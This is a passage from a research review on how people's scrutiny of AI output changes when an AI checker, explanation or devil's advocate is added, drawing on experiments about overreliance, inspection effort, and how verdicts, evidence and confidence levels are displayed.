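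Both models are now far behind current ones, so these results may overstate what people can do. In the first study, people ended 72 conversations with a correct answer although the model's own answer was wrong. In 40 of them, they had drawn contradictions out of the model, pieced together the answer from its replies, or both. A more capable model would probably contradict itself less. The version published at the AAAI conference, *Confirmation Bias* (2026), treats the first study as preliminary and limits the negative results to the simple methods tested. Both studies concern trust in an AI's answer, not in a second AI's approval of it.

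### Less time and less attention

People who saw AI explanations spent about half as long on each correct judgement as people who had the full article. Reading an explanation takes less time than searching an article, so the faster pace alone doesn't show carelessness. People given retrieved passages also worked faster, and they caught the most errors. But Irons and colleagues excluded responses from people who had barely opened the supporting material, so the experiment may understate how much people relax their checking.

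A factory-style experiment isolates the loss of attention better. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) had people search images of circuit boards for defects. Some worked alone, and others received boards that a robot had already inspected. The robot was quite reliable but missed five defects. People working after it found an average of 3.3 of those five, while people working alone found 4.2. Both groups searched nearly all of each board and rated their effort as high. The people working after the robot seem to have looked in the same places but paid less attention to what they saw.

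In any pipeline that requires a person's approval, a log showing that the reviewer opened every file would not reveal this kind of lapse, and the reviewer might not notice it either.

People seem to relax more when they think the earlier check was good. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* reviews earlier experiments on pairs of inspectors. People are more likely to put in less effort when they follow a partner who performs well. Experiments with a moderately reliable partner found no drop in effort, and people sometimes worked harder to make up for a poor one. If reviewers of AI research behave the same way, they will relax most when the checker leaves the fewest errors to find. But unlike inspectors, who can see how well a partner is doing, readers of a new research finding may never learn whether the critic was right.

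Some users may trust unchecked AI output even when a system requires their approval at key steps. Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026), in *Usable Is Not Enough*, built a system for literature reviews that cannot proceed until the researcher approves the search strategy, the selection of papers and the final report. After about 15 minutes with it, 35% of 63 users reported high trust in AI summaries that nobody had checked further. The study measured reported trust rather than behavior, and it did not compare the system with a version without checkpoints.

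No published trial seems to have randomised only a label such as "checked by another AI" and measured how closely people examined the work. The instruction used by Irons and colleagues comes close, but their participants also read a persuasive explanation and could not open the article. *Does More Advice Help?* varied the stated source of a second opinion, but everyone in that comparison saw an opinion. A direct test would give reviewers the same studies, code and data, plant errors in some of the studies, and add the label at random. Comparing the share of errors caught with and without the label would show whether the label alone reduces scrutiny.

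### Whether more errors get through

In the circuit-board experiment, people caught 84% of the critical defects when working alone and 66% when working after the robot. By the break-even formula, the robot and the person together miss fewer defects than the person alone if the robot catches more than 53% of them. A quite reliable robot probably does, so the boards were probably still better inspected overall, even though people paid less attention.

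The explanations in the CSIRO experiment did not remove any wrong answers before people saw them, so any loss of vigilance let more errors through. If 30 out of 100 answers were wrong, people with the full article would accept about 8 of the wrong answers, and people with an explanation would accept about 18. To offset this difference, a checker would have to remove 56% of the wrong answers beforehand. The strict checker in the example exceeds that threshold by removing 90%, but the weak one removes only 40%.

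*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports a Google DeepMind experiment in which people fact-checked AI-written sentences with or without help from an AI fact-checker. Once the pool of participants had gained practice, those who saw the checker's evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence were less accurate than those who worked alone. This result covers only the 280 sentences on which the checker was least sure, where it was right about 60% of the time. The same display had done no measurable harm when participants were beginners, but it became harmful as their own judgement improved. This is consistent with the formula, in which careful reviewers have more accuracy to lose.

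### AI devil's advocates in group decisions

In the experiments so far, people mostly received the check as support for an answer or as a finished verdict. A disconfirming agent can also argue with the people making the decision. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024), groups predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend, with recommendations from a model that was right 66% of the time. A devil's advocate running on GPT-3.5 challenged either the model's recommendation or the group's majority view. It either asked critical questions at the start or took part throughout the discussion.

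Only the advocate that attacked the recommendation and answered the group's arguments made groups significantly better at deciding when to follow the model. Groups improved mainly on defendants similar to those in the model's training data, for whom its recommendations were already more reliable. The researchers had deliberately left Black defendants with few previous offences out of that data, and the model was right about them only 48% of the time.

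Groups that faced this advocate performed best but rated their own performance and teamwork lowest. Having to answer an objection may make people less sure of themselves. Reading that a conclusion has survived objections might reassure them instead, because it gives them nothing to answer. User ratings could also mislead a pipeline's developers, since the most useful critic may leave people least satisfied with their work.

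*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) later reported a larger gain. In the study, 138 groups of three chose between job candidates, and each member held some facts that the others lacked. With an AI facilitator, 56.5% of groups agreed on the right candidate, compared with 32.6% without one. The facilitator did not know the answer. It summarised the discussion, encouraged quiet members to speak and played devil's advocate, so the gain can't be credited to devil's advocacy alone and may have come mostly from getting people to share what they knew.

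An AI advocate can also make disagreement easier for people with little power. Junior members of the groups in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) felt less isolated when the AI also disagreed. But they described the AI's effect on decisions as subtle and questioned whether it was worth the mental effort. In Nemeth's experiments, people who role-played dissent had less effect than people who sincerely disagreed, but none of these studies compared an AI advocate with a sincere dissenter.

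### Verdicts, objections and error rates

A pipeline can show readers the critic's verdict, the objections and evidence behind it, or a figure for how reliable the critic is. Jain and colleagues compared nine displays of their fact-checker's work with no display, using a separate group of people for each condition. The table shows how each display affected accuracy on the 280 difficult sentences, before people had much practice.

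| What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results only | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quoted evidence | Better | No clear change |
| Verdict only | Better | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | Better | Worse |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | Better | Worse |
| Opposing cases for both verdicts | No clear change | No clear change |

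Only the quoted evidence improved accuracy overall, from about 69% to 73%. Reasoning with a verdict helped most when the AI was right but misled people most when the AI was wrong. A verdict alone did not cause significant overreliance, although people were somewhat less accurate when it was wrong. This may explain why second opinions without reasons did not increase reliance on the AI, while the explanations in the CSIRO experiment did.

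These results favour showing the evidence behind an objection, such as the failed rerun or the passage that contradicts the claim, without the critic's overall judgement. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of what makes people scrutinise AI output, similarly distinguishes pointing to specific content that is likely to be wrong from reminding people that errors are possible. But the fact-checker's evidence was a few quotations about a single sentence. An objection to a research finding may depend on a chain of reasoning, and without it readers might not see why the evidence matters. Evidence also stopped helping once people had gained practice.

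Showing people arguments for both sides is a less certain remedy. In the fact-checking experiment, these arguments neither helped nor harmed, and people may have ignored them. In the first study by Recchia and colleagues, reading both sides helped participants when the model was wrong. They could then question the model, which may have made the arguments more useful.

Letting people request a second opinion could also reduce overreliance. In a third experiment, *Does More Advice Help?* made second opinions available only on request, and slightly over a third of people asked for one. When the second opinions usually agreed with the AI, people who asked accepted 47% of the AI's wrong recommendations, while similar people without the option accepted 61%. Those who asked did not reject significantly more of the correct recommendations. This comparison involved only 31 matched pairs, and people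 who ask for another opinion may differ in ways the matching missed.

In the fact-checking experiment, people relied too much on the checker even when they were told how reliable it was. Jain and colleagues gave a confidence level for each verdict, such as "low (65%)", and told people to treat it roughly as the chance that the verdict was right. The confidence levels were fairly well calibrated, but when a verdict was wrong, people who saw it with its confidence level still did worse than people who worked unaided.

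Nobody seems to have tested whether it helps to show readers a checker's known error rates, which are different from a confidence level for one verdict. Readers would have to combine those rates with the share of conclusions that were right before checking, and the UK analysts who used ACH mostly ignored such background rates. A pipeline could do the calculation for readers if it has measured its checker with planted errors and has a reasonable estimate of the starting share. In the example, it would report that about half of the conclusions that pass the weak checker are right.

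The system can also use the checker's confidence to decide which cases people review. The fact-checker was right on 87.7% of all 1,918 sentences. When Jain and colleagues kept its verdict wherever it was confident and used several people's combined ratings for each of the other 280 sentences, accuracy rose to 89.3%. It reached 91.3% when those people also saw the quoted evidence. This approach works only if the checker's confidence is well calibrated and people are more accurate than the checker on the cases they receive.
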